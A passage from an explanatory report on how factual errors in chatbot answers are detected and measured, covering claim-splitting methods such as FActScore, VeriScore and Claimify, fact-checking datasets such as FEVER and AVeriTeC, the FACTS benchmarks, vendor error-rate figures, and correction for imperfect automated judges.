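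Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection becomes possible for every numbered list of candidates if the detector also receives false statements labeled as false. The detector only has to check whether the model can output any of the statements labeled false so far. In the lottery, labeling "ticket 3 wins" as false would immediately show that the chatbot can output a false statement.

### What the theorems mean for real detectors

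Both theorems describe what happens eventually in an endless sequence, and they give no error rate for a real detector. A program that is right 95% of the time would be useful to a publisher but counts as a failure in the game. The game also assumes that every statement is either true or false, which excludes vague or disputed ones. Karbasi and colleagues argue that their simplifications make the negative result stronger, because the detector fails even with unlimited computing power and error-free examples. Their argument is reasonable for a detector that must work for every candidate, but a real one may only need to work for one kind of text.

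The negative theorem also applies to a model's whole output, which fails if it contains a single false statement. Judging one claim at a time is easy in this game. A program that labels a claim false until it appears in the sequence will eventually be right, because every truth eventually appears. This method would not work with a real corpus, which lacks many truths.

The positive theorem needs an equally unrealistic supply of examples, since the adversary must eventually label every possible statement. The detector reports no problem until it receives a labeled example of a falsehood that the model can output. Karbasi and colleagues see the theorem as support for training with human feedback, but they leave open how many labeled falsehoods a detector needs and what happens if some labels are wrong.

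Research on generating text has begun to consider error rates. In the usual version of that game, an algorithm succeeds if it makes only finitely many errors, even if that means a billion errors before the first correct statement. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, instead limit the share of steps with an error in the long run. If *W*ₜ is the set of steps with an error among the first *t*, the limit is

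lim sup |*W*ₜ| / *t* ≤ β, as *t* grows without end.

An algorithm that errs at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on never stops making errors, but its long-run error rate is zero. For every β above 0 and up to 1, Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection of languages for which the lowest long-run error rate an algorithm can achieve is β. These results apply to generation. For detection, Karbasi and colleagues list as future work the similar question of whether a program could tell if the density of hallucinations exceeds a given threshold.

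The debate over proofs that all language models must hallucinate also involves the difference between whether a model ever errs and how often it does. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that, with enough good data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of an error can be made arbitrarily small even if the model errs on infinitely many inputs. Xu accepts this when future questions resemble the training data, but says real use doesn't guarantee that they will. He adds that a detector has the same problem as the model it checks, because it will also encounter cases unlike its training data.

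Anyone building a detector should therefore collect labeled falsehoods as well as trusted text. But if the true and false examples differ in style, the detector can learn to recognize style instead of truth. *Judging by the Cover*, a September 2026 audit of such datasets, found that 25% of the true answers in the two-choice version of TruthfulQA open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. A simple classifier using only six such features, including length and hedging, told true from false answers 68.9% of the time without seeing the questions. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, had already shown that a few simple rules could reach 79.6% on an older multiple-choice version with the questions hidden.

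The audit also included a test set in which the false answers had the style typical of true ones. A classifier based on the small model Llama 3.2 3B and trained on the original TruthfulQA pairs scored 26.7% on it, well below chance. After training on a subset with most of the style differences removed, it scored 45.0%, still too low to be useful as a truth check. Developers should therefore test a detector on examples whose style doesn't indicate whether they are true, and measure its errors on the kind of text it will check.

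### Is verification only matching against a better corpus?

A defender of matching could say that fact-checkers also compare texts. Comparing the chatbot's Curie paragraph with the official Nobel Prize page revealed the error, because the page gives 1911 and the chatbot gave 1912. By this argument, a program could do the same with a collection of true and current statements.

For some questions a complete collection exists, so even a missing entry is informative. The official list of Nobel laureates is complete, so if Curie is not among the literature laureates, she did not win that prize. This inference relies on the closed-world assumption, which treats any statement missing from a knowledge base as false. The assumption is sound for a register that records every case, such as a club's membership list or a flight's passenger list. Sometimes the entry itself makes the claim true, as with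 a company that is registered because it is in the register.

The assumption that a missing claim is false fails for collections that nobody has tried to make complete. Most births are never reported in newspapers, so a program that applied the assumption to a news archive would wrongly conclude that they never happened. When a claim is missing from such a collection, the verdict should usually be "not enough evidence". Even a complete register covers only a certain subject up to a certain date. A program using a list of Nobel laureates from 1910 would wrongly reject the claim that Marie Curie won the chemistry prize, because she won it in 1911.

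The defender is right that verification often ends in a comparison, but the checker has other work to do first. They have to interpret the Curie sentence, then find her under whatever form of her name the Nobel list uses. They also have to choose a source that deserves trust, because someone compiled the list from the Academy's decisions, and a program that consults it will repeat any mistakes in it.

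### Claims that comparison or calculation can settle

A few kinds of claim need little or no judgment once the checker has stated them precisely.

| Claim | How to settle it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A document contains these words | Search the document | Whether the words are true, and whether the context changes their meaning |
| A cited work exists | Look it up in a complete catalog | Whether the work supports the statement |
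| A calculation is correct | Repeat it | Whether the numbers and the method are the right ones |
| A formal proof is valid | Run a proof checker | Whether the theorem says what the text claims |

A search of complete court records would have exposed the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca* before the lawyer filed his brief. If a catalog is incomplete, a missing entry is only a reason to look further. Checking arithmetic doesn't require a corpus, since a calculator can show that 1241 times 123 is 152,643 even if no one has written it down.

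A formal proof is written in a language precise enough for a program to check every step against fixed rules. If the proof passes and the checker works correctly, the theorem follows from its axioms. A person still has to compare the formal theorem with the claim in ordinary language, because a translation that leaves out one condition can turn a false claim into a different statement that is true and provable.

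## Splitting a text into claims that can be checked

Most claims in a chatbot's answer can't be looked up as written, because they share sentences with other claims, rely on pronouns, or are mixed with opinions and advice. A person or program first has to split the answer into single claims, and how they split it affects the result of the check.

### Why one verdict for the whole answer is not enough

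Long answers usually mix true and false statements. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked chatbots for biographies and found that ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information. In 40% of its sentences, Wikipedia supported some pieces but not others. A single verdict on the whole text would not distinguish an answer with one wrong date from an answer that is wrong throughout.

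Suppose an answer contains 50 claims, each of which is right with a probability of 0.98, independently of the others. The probability that all 50 are right is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.364.

Although 98% of the claims are correct, only about 36% of such answers are free of error. For 95% of the answers to be free of error, each claim would need about a 99.9% chance of being correct.

Real errors are rarely independent. A chatbot that confuses two people with the same name gets many facts wrong at once, and Min and colleagues suggest that early errors partly explain why accuracy fell towards the end of the biographies. When errors cluster, more answers are free of them. At a claim-level accuracy of 98%, all the errors could fall in 2% of the answers, or every answer could contain one wrong claim. Anyone who reports claim-level accuracy should therefore also report the share of answers without an error.

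### From a paragraph to a list of claims

The work takes four steps:

1. Separate statements of fact from opinions, advice and fiction. If a sentence mixes them, keep only the factual part.
2. Split each remaining sentence into single claims.
3. Replace pronouns and vague references with names, dates and places from the surrounding text, so that each claim stands alone. Researchers call this decontextualization.
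4. Drop claims that nobody could check, such as "the play has key themes", and record that they were dropped, because an unchecked statement isn't a supported one.

The Curie paragraph contains no opinions or advice, and it yields eight claims:

1. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw.
2. Marie Curie was born in 1867.
3. Marie Curie received a share of the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics.
4. Pierre Curie received a share of the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics.
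5. Pierre Curie was Marie Curie's husband.
6. Marie Curie received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912.
7. Marie Curie received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of radium and polonium.
8. Marie Curie was the first person to win two Nobel Prizes.

Only claim 6 is false, so the paragraph scores 7 out of 8, or 87.5%. A checker who judged whole sentences would give the same paragraph 2 out of 3, or 67%. One who split claim 7 into separate claims about radium and polonium, and added "Marie Curie received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry" as another claim, would give it 9 out of 10, or 90%.

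A poorly designed program might split claim 8 into "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes" and "Marie Curie was the first person to win a Nobel Prize". The second is false, since the first prizes date from 1901, but the chatbot never wrote it. The checker would count the program's error as the chatbot's.

### FActScore, VeriScore and Claimify

FActScore replaced the single verdict with a percentage. Min and colleagues chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages and asked three systems of the time for a biography of each. A language model drafted a split into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and human annotators corrected it. Other annotators then compared each fact with the English Wikipedia. The score for a biography is

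number of supported facts / number of all facts,

and a system's score is the average over the biographies that it agreed to write. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from about 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Because the annotation cost about $4 per biography, the researchers also built an automated version, whose estimates came within two percentage points of the human scores.

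The score measures how well Wikipedia supports a text, and it gives every fact the same weight, so a false accusation of a crime counts no more than a wrong birth year. It also assumes that everything in a text can be checked, which is nearly true of biographies but not of most other answers. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that SAFE, a successor to FActScore, extracted "claims" such as "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better". FActScore itself left pronouns in place, as in "His notable film credits include The Game."

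VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which Song and colleagues define as single events or states with the details, such as time and place, that identify them. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." remains one claim. By this rule, Curie's birthplace and birth year would also form one claim. The program reads up to three sentences before the current one and one after it to resolve pronouns as it extracts claims. In 360 comparisons with SAFE, human annotators preferred SAFE's list only 26 times, but Song and colleagues had left out SAFE's last step, a relevance check, to save time and money.

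VeriScore also takes account of how much an answer contains. If *S* of an answer's *T* claims have support, and *K* is the typical number of claims for this kind of question (the median over all the models compared), then

precision *P* = *S*/*T*, recall *R* = min(*S*/*K*, 1), score = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

With *K* = 20, the eight Curie claims would have a precision of 0.875, a recall of 0.35 and a score of 0.5.

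Claimify adds a step for handling ambiguous sentences. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", which could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the context wouldn't lead most readers to the same interpretation, Claimify drops the whole sentence. It puts inferred context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so a checker can see which words weren't in the original text.

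Metropolitansky and Larson compared four methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. DnD, a 2024 method, splits sentences and adds context in a single step.

| Method | Claims tested | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable details captured | Uncheckable details kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
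| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore's claims are clean, but it misses almost half of the checkable details, so the checker can't catch errors in them. Claimify has the best balance in this test, but its developers designed the test and used a language model to grade the results. They agreed with 97% of the model's coverage labels in a sample of 80 sentences.

### When a claim loses its context

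A claim can make sense on its own and still lack the context needed to check it. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A checker might find that Smith opposes regulation of AI and call the claim false, although the sentence was right about the podcast. They therefore test whether adding context changes the verdict. A language model writes a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, the program searches for evidence on both versions, and the researchers compare the verdicts.

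With Google as the search engine, the two versions got different verdicts for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and 11.9% to 13.0% of the other methods'. Some of these differences may come from the search rather than the missing context. In another 8% to 10% of cases, the search results supported both versions, but the evidence for the short version didn't support the long one. For example, from a sentence about Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, the extracted claim is only that Miller "has been described as an architect". A search could confirm that claim with a page about a John Miller who designs buildings.

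Splitting can also remove the source of a statement. *CREDENCE* (2026) discusses the example of a claim that a Facebook post says 11 photos are from the 1918 flu pandemic. FActScore's method split this claim into two statements with a weaker link to the post. Checking whether the post says this is different from checking whether the photos are from 1918, because the post could be wrong.

### How far the splitting method moves the score

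In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) compared different splitting methods on the same texts, which were biographies of 500 people by each of 12 language models. The average number of claims per biography that followed from the original sentences ranged from 20.0 to 42.3 depending on the method, and the FActScore also changed. One method, based on grammatical analysis, turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil". Wanner and colleagues recommend checking every claim against its source sentence and deleting those that don't follow from it. For their own method, this removed only 1.2 of 43.5 claims per biography.

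Even one method can give different results for the same text. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore twice on the same set of answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. Changing the set of models that determines *K* changed the final score of identical answers by more than 0.1. Two human annotators read 300 of the extracted claims and agreed that 24 were not claims.

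Small mistakes in splitting may matter little. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking veterinary answers, split 11 of 120 text segments incorrectly. Correcting these splits by hand changed the combined scores of those 11 segments by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 averaged over all 120. Most of the flaws were minor, such as a slight shift in meaning, so the result doesn't contradict the larger differences between whole methods.

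Researchers also disagree about whether splitting makes verdicts more accurate. *QuanTemp* (2024) reports a large gain on claims that involve numbers. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports no consistent gain, although splitting raised the cost to two to four times as much. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting numerical claims into yes-or-no questions made verdicts worse, mainly because some questions led the model to side issues.

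Whether splitting helps may depend partly on whether each part of a claim has its own evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised F1, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, by 0.06 on a dataset that had separate evidence for each part. When every part was paired with the evidence for the whole claim instead, splitting brought no real gain on that dataset and lowered F1 by 0.07 on another. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that when a compound claim is left whole, the model may accept all of it on evidence for one part. It therefore makes sense to split a claim only as far as a checker can find separate evidence for each part.

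Two scores are comparable only if both come from the same splitting method with the same settings. A difference of a few points between two chatbots means little if one was scored with FActScore and the other with VeriScore.

### Padding and omissions

Adding easy claims to a text raises its percentage of supported claims. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden that only repeated "Biden is a human" ten times would get a perfect score. Adding those ten sentences to a biography with five correct claims out of ten would raise its score from 50% to 75%. To prevent this, *Core* counts only claims that are informative and don't repeat one another.

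True statements that don't answer the question are harder to exclude. Amatya and colleagues found them in about two fifths of the long answers they tested. When they removed the irrelevant claims, the precision of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 35.1% to 28.3% on biographies and from 61.8% to 49.1% on other factual requests. These drops are probably too large, because only 55% of the claims removed by the language model that sorted them were actually irrelevant.

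A list of claims extracted from a text can't show what the text leaves out. A biography of Marie Curie that never mentions her Nobel Prizes could score 100%, and a medical note could be correct in every line but omit an allergy. VeriScore's recall formula doesn't solve this, because any *K* supported claims give full recall, however unimportant they are. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead starts from a list of facts a good answer should contain, weighted by importance, and measures how many the answer covers. The score then depends on who compiled the list and set the weights. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) includes a simpler method, in which a language model reads the answer and names the missing facts.

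### True claims that mislead together

A writer can also deceive by rearranging true statements. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of Amy, whose partner Mike was violent. They broke up, and she later spent an evening with another man, John. A summary that puts the evening with John first suggests that Amy provoked the violence, even though every event took place.

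Zheng and colleagues built a test called MontageLie from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A language model broke each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new summary in which the events happen in the shuffled order. The degree of shuffling is the share of event pairs in the wrong order. At the hardest level, the degree is between 0.05 and 0.15, so a summary with ten events, which form 45 pairs, would have only three to six pairs reversed. People checked 50 cases and found that at least 96% of the false summaries at every level changed the meaning, and at least 98% kept the original events intact.

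FActScore, running on GPT-4o mini, had an average AUROC of 0.50 at telling true summaries from false ones, no better than guessing. The same model reached 0.64 when it compared the whole summary with the source at once, so splitting had removed information that the model could partly use. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues more generally that a flat list of yes-or-no checks cannot express order or grouping.

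Zheng and colleagues propose a score that includes the order:

DoveScore = α × *E* × *O* + (1 − α) × *D*.

*E* is the share of events that are correct, *D* is the share of descriptions, such as "octopuses have three hearts", that are correct, and α is the share of facts that are events. *O* is 1 minus the degree of shuffling. A text with ten correct events and no descriptions, but with five of the 45 pairs of events reversed, would score 0.89 instead of 1. DoveScore's average AUROC was 0.65, barely above that of the whole-text comparison, and at the hardest level it did slightly worse than the best existing method.

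A newer model might be better at recognizing the order of events, but FActScore would still fail this test because every fact on the list is true. The list also has to include the connections between the facts. In Amy's case, a checker would add the claim "Mike became violent after Amy went out with John", which the source contradicts.

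## Finding evidence and reaching a verdict

Once the claims are listed, a checker looks for evidence on each one and decides what that evidence shows. Programs can do much of this work, but they make mistakes too, so anyone who uses one to count errors has to know how often it is wrong.

### Checking one claim

Suppose a checker takes the sixth claim from the Curie paragraph, "Marie Curie received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912", without knowing the answer. The work has six steps:

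1. Write search queries. A query that contains "1912" favors pages with the same mistake, so "When did Marie Curie receive the Nobel Prize in Chemistry?" is better.
2. Retrieve documents and read the relevant passages in full.
3. Judge the sources. A competent source is in a position to know, and an independent one did not take its information from another source on the list.
4. Decide whether each passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
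5. Reconcile conflicts. If a museum brochure gives 1912 and the official Nobel page gives 1911, the official page counts for more, because it comes from the organization that keeps the record.
6. Give a verdict, with the evidence and the date of the check.

Searching for a claim's exact wording often fails because the evidence may use other words. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "Fiji's largest island is Kauai". A sentence calling Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island refutes this without mentioning Fiji. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition between fact-checking programs. Many of the top teams considered it essential to generate questions about a claim instead of just searching for its wording.

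The fourth step can involve an easily overlooked assumption, in this case that Curie won the chemistry prize only once. A page that gives 1911 as the year does not by itself rule out 1912, because a person can win the same prize twice, as John Bardeen did in physics. The checker also needs the complete list of laureates, which shows only one chemistry prize for Curie.

Sometimes good sources support different conclusions. One claim in the competition, from November 2020, was that the USA had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. Total emissions fell from 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but an estimate for 2018 showed a rise of 3.4%. The annotators labeled the claim "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", a verdict that also covers claims that rely on selected figures.

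The date of the check matters because a verdict can become outdated. A claim about a company's chief executive may be true in March and false in April, and a reader who finds the verdict in May needs to know when someone checked the claim.

### Why "not enough evidence" has to be a verdict

The sentence "Shakira is a Colombian singer, songwriter, dancer, and record producer" doesn't refute the claim "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships. Thorne and colleagues therefore told their annotators to choose "not enough information" unless they found more explicit evidence, such as a report that Canada had denied her citizenship. A checker that could only answer "true" or "false" would have to guess, and a reader couldn't tell the guess from a verdict based on evidence.

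Some automatic checkers have only two labels, "supported" and "not supported". The second label covers both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims for which the checker found no evidence. If a chatbot gives a private person's birthday correctly but no public page mentions it, the checker labels the birthday "not supported". A chatbot that writes about obscure people can therefore seem less accurate than it is.

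An editor can correct a refuted claim from the evidence, but a claim marked "not enough evidence" needs more research or has to be removed. The checker should record the queries used and the collections searched, so that this verdict doesn't become an excuse for a short search.

### How a search can mislead the checker

Five websites that give the same date may amount to only one source, because four of them may have copied the fifth. If three sources each have an independent 10% chance of giving a wrong date, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. If two of them copied the third, that chance is 10%.

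A copy check can show that sources have a common origin if they share long passages, but not if one has reworded another. The checker therefore also has to trace references back to where the information first appeared.

Some people also publish pages to deceive, and others publish chatbot answers without checking them. A search program may find a chatbot's mistake on the web and treat it as support for the same mistake. AVeriTeC's organizers reduced this risk by limiting evidence to documents that were on the web before the claim was made. That rule keeps out later pages that repeat the claim, but not older false ones. Outside a competition, the rule would also exclude useful evidence, such as a later correction.

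Outdated pages are harder to recognize because they were often right when someone wrote them. The checker has to compare the page's date with the period the claim is about. For private facts there may be no page, and the search will instead return pages about other people with the same name.

The right document can also reach the program in unusable form. One AVeriTeC team found that for 297 of 500 claims, the organizers' software had failed to extract the text of at least one key document correctly. Another team improved its results by adding text from PDFs and transcripts of YouTube videos.

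### FEVER and AVeriTeC

Researchers need large sets of claims with known verdicts to test a fact-checking program. FEVER, short for Fact Extraction and VERification, was the first very large one, with 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote claims based on sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages, then altered many of the claims, for example by negating them or swapping one name for another. Other annotators, who did not see the original sentence, labeled each claim as supported, refuted or not enough information. For the first two labels, they also selected the sentences that justified the verdict.

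Thorne and colleagues built a simple program to show how hard the task was. It retrieved the Wikipedia pages whose wording was most similar to the claim, chose sentences from them the same way, and passed those to a classifier for the verdict. It reached the right verdict on 50.9% of the test claims, where random guessing would give about 33%. When it also had to produce the right evidence for supported and refuted claims, its score dropped to 31.9%, which means it gave the right verdict without the right evidence on about 19% of claims.

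FEVER's claims are easier to research than most claims in the news. *CFEVER* (2024), which describes a Chinese counterpart, reports that 87% of FEVER's claims require only one Wikipedia page. Schlichtkrull and colleagues also object that claims written for a dataset do not represent the ones people make in real life.

The AVeriTeC dataset uses claims that 50 fact-checking organizations had already investigated. It had 4,568 claims at first, and the organizers added 1,215 for the 2024 competition. One annotator rewrites the claim so that it makes sense on its own, and a second breaks the research into questions and answers and gives a verdict. A third sees only the questions and answers and independently gives a verdict. If the two verdicts differ, new annotators repeat the last two stages. If the verdicts still differ, the organizers discard the claim.

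The competition drew 21 teams, and 18 of them beat the organizers' own program. The winner, TUDA_MAI, scored 63%, while the organizers' program scored 11%. A team gets credit for a claim only if its verdict is right and its evidence passes a threshold. Without the evidence requirement, a program that labeled every claim "refuted" would have scored about 64%, because fact-checkers mostly investigate claims that turn out to be false.

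The organizers, however, scored the evidence with METEOR, which measures how closely two texts agree in wording. A team that proved the same point with different evidence could therefore lose credit. The results may also be somewhat too high, because the documents supplied for some claims included fact-checkers' articles that had already settled those claims. The organizers later released a version without these articles.

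The 2025 competition replaced METEOR with a score from a language model that compares the evidence. It also restricted teams to open models and put more weight on efficiency (*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, 2025). The scores from the two years are therefore not comparable.

### How far people agree

Programs are scored against human verdicts, so errors in those verdicts become errors in the score. For FEVER, five annotators labeled each of 7,506 claims. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.68, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When Thorne and colleagues checked 227 examples themselves, they found only four wrong labels, but the selected evidence was insufficient more often.

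The annotators also missed some valid evidence. They found 72% of the relevant sentences that experts found with no time limit. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", one expert listed 34 additional sentences, mostly from his filmography. A program that cites one of those sentences may be right but lose points.

In AVeriTeC, 20% to 28% of the claims, depending on the part of the dataset, needed another round because the first two verdicts differed. The trained annotators who gave those verdicts worked from the same questions and answers. Professional fact-checkers who each started from scratch would also have to choose their own evidence, so these figures don't show how often two of them would agree.

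Political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013) that professional fact-checking has no sound method. They objected that fact-checkers choose statements without a clear rule, combine or split them before rating them, and give verdicts on predictions and disputed causal claims. Michelle Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that Uscinski and Butler generalized from selected examples, and that fact-checking organizations largely agree when they rate the same claim.

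Amazeen's reply is good evidence that the organizations apply similar standards, but weaker evidence that their verdicts are true, since they may consult the same experts or read each other's articles. Uscinski and Butler's criticism is strongest for claims about causes, which make up 16% of AVeriTeC's newer test claims. It hardly applies to a claim about the date of a Nobel Prize. Anyone who tests a program against human labels should report results by type of claim and have someone reread the cases where the program and the label differ.

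### SAFE and the FACTS benchmarks

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), automates the whole procedure for long answers. A language model splits the answer into claims, writes Google queries for each one, reads the results and decides whether they support the claim. Its verdicts matched those of paid human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76. If SAFE was right wherever it agreed with the annotators, it was right on about 93% of the claims. The true figure is probably lower, because SAFE and the annotators can make the same mistake.

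*FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with a search of Wikipedia and compared the results with SAFE's. The correlation was 0.93 for the number of supported claims and 0.82 for the number of unsupported ones. The lower correlation for unsupported claims is plausible, because a claim that one collection doesn't support may have support in another.

Google's FACTS suite tests four ways a model can get facts right or wrong. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for 15 models. The newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (The Aggregate Digest, 2026) lists the leaders as of late March 2026, before the release of models such as GPT-6 Astra.

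| Test | Task | Best score, December 2025 | Best score, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Write a long answer using only a given document | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 74.2% | GPT-5.2, 76.2% |
| Multimodal | Answer a question about an image | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 46.9% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 46.9% |
| Parametric | Answer a short question from memory | Gemini 3 Pro, 76.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 78.9% |
| Search | Answer a short question with a search tool | Gemini 3 Pro, 83.8% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 85.6% |
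| Average of the four | | Gemini 3 Pro, 68.8% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 67.7% |

It is unclear why the best average was lower in March. Cheng and colleagues kept only memory questions that five open models had all answered incorrectly, and removed search questions that a Gemini model could answer without searching. Low scores therefore don't mean that models get a third of everyday facts wrong. To keep the answers from going out of date, they chose facts that don't change or questions that name a year.

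Language models also grade the responses. In the grounding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each decide whether the document supports every claim in a response. They also reject responses that are too vague to answer the request, because a model could otherwise get a high score by saying almost nothing. The final score is the average of the two judges' results.

To choose the judges, the researchers compared several models' judgments with human ratings of 320 responses. People rated 252 of the responses grounded and 68 ungrounded. Readers can use the published precision and recall to calculate how many responses in each group a judge flagged as ungrounded.

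| Judge | Ungrounded responses flagged (of 68) | Grounded responses flagged by mistake (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (old panel) | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-4o (old panel) | 20 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old panel) | 19 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (new panel) | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 (new panel) | 46 | 69 |

The new judges catch more errors but raise more false alarms. They agreed with people on 76% and 72% of the responses, while a judge that accepted every response would have agreed with them on 79%. Cheng and colleagues therefore based their choice on a measure that gives equal weight to performance on grounded and ungrounded responses, rather than on accuracy.

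The choice of judges also shifts the scores. On these 320 responses, the old panel would have given an average score of 86% and the new panel 70%, while people accepted 79%. The change of judges may explain much of the difference in scores between the two versions of the test, which use the same prompts. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash led the first version with 83.6%. The much newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% on the second.

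### Do cited pages support the sentences?

Chatbots with web search add links to their sentences, and many readers assume they could confirm a sentence by clicking its link. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) had people check whether the citations from four search engines of the time supported the statements they were attached to. It measured citation recall, which is the share of statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision, which is the share of citations that support their statement.

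On average, 74.5% of the citations supported their statements, with a range from 63.6% to 89.5%. Bing Chat had the highest rate, but its citations fully supported only 58.7% of its statements. A reader who checked only Bing Chat's links would have found most of them sound, and might not have noticed how many statements lacked full support.

Those products are now several generations old. FACTS Grounding gives a more recent figure for a related task, in which the model works from one document and doesn't have to find its sources. Even so, the judges failed about a quarter of the responses from the best model as of December 2025. One unsupported claim is enough to fail a long response, so the share of unsupported claims must be smaller than that.

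A supporting page shows only that a sentence is grounded, so the reader still has to judge the page itself.

### Measuring errors in real use

Test questions are often unusually hard, so developers also measure errors on the kinds of requests that their users make. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, gives these results:

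| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column helps show whether a model makes fewer errors only because it says less. GPT-5 (thinking) made about a third as many errors per claim as o3 and gave nearly as many correct claims.

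Later figures for the same model differ. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, as reported by the news site Aigazine, lists errors in 1.1% of GPT-5 (thinking)'s claims and major errors in 7.3% of its responses, compared with 0.8% and 5.8% for GPT-5.2. That test used prompts meant to resemble ChatGPT conversations and a grading model with web access. Between the two reports, GPT-5's rate of incorrect claims fell by three quarters, while its rate of responses with major errors rose by half. The model may have changed a little, but differences in the prompts, the grader or the definition of an error more likely explain these shifts.

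According to the *Public evidence library*, a website that records companies' claims, OpenAI said in 2026 that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. It also made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in conversations where users had reported a factual error, OpenAI said. These are relative reductions, so they don't show how many errors remain. A drop from 20% to 10% and a drop from 2% to 1% would both be reported as a 50% reduction.

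Conversations that users reported are a useful source of real errors, but they are a biased sample. Answers vary by chance, so if researchers choose conversations in which a model made a mistake, even the same model might do better on a second try. A new model can therefore look improved without being more reliable. To avoid this, a developer can run both models again on the same prompts and also test them on a random sample of conversations.

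*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes separate evaluations for false statements about the world and for errors about material the user supplies. The model had the best results of any Claude model tested on nearly every honesty measure. These results can be used to compare Anthropic's models with each other, but they can't be compared with OpenAI's error rates because the tests are different.

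Even one company's reports may not be comparable over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that graders, datasets and other details change, so readers should generally not compare its safety scores with those in earlier cards. The two sets of figures for GPT-5 show that comparisons of factual errors need the same caution.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Suppose 5% of the claims in a set are false, and a judge is right 90% of the time on both true and false claims. Out of 1,000 claims, 50 are false, and the judge flags 45 of them. It also wrongly flags 95 of the 950 true claims, so only 45 of its 140 flags (32%) are correct. Someone who took the flags at face value would report an error rate of 14%, almost three times the real rate.

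This happens because true claims far outnumber false ones, so even a low error rate on true claims produces many false alarms. The problem gets worse as chatbots improve. If only 1% of the claims were false, the same judge would flag 108 out of 1,000, and only nine of those flags would be correct.

The true error rate can be recovered if the judge's own error rates are known. Let *p* be the real share of false claims, *s* the share of false claims that the judge flags, and *f* the share of true claims that it flags by mistake. The share of all claims that it flags is then

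*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*,

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

In the example, this gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05, the correct rate. Epidemiologists use the same formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

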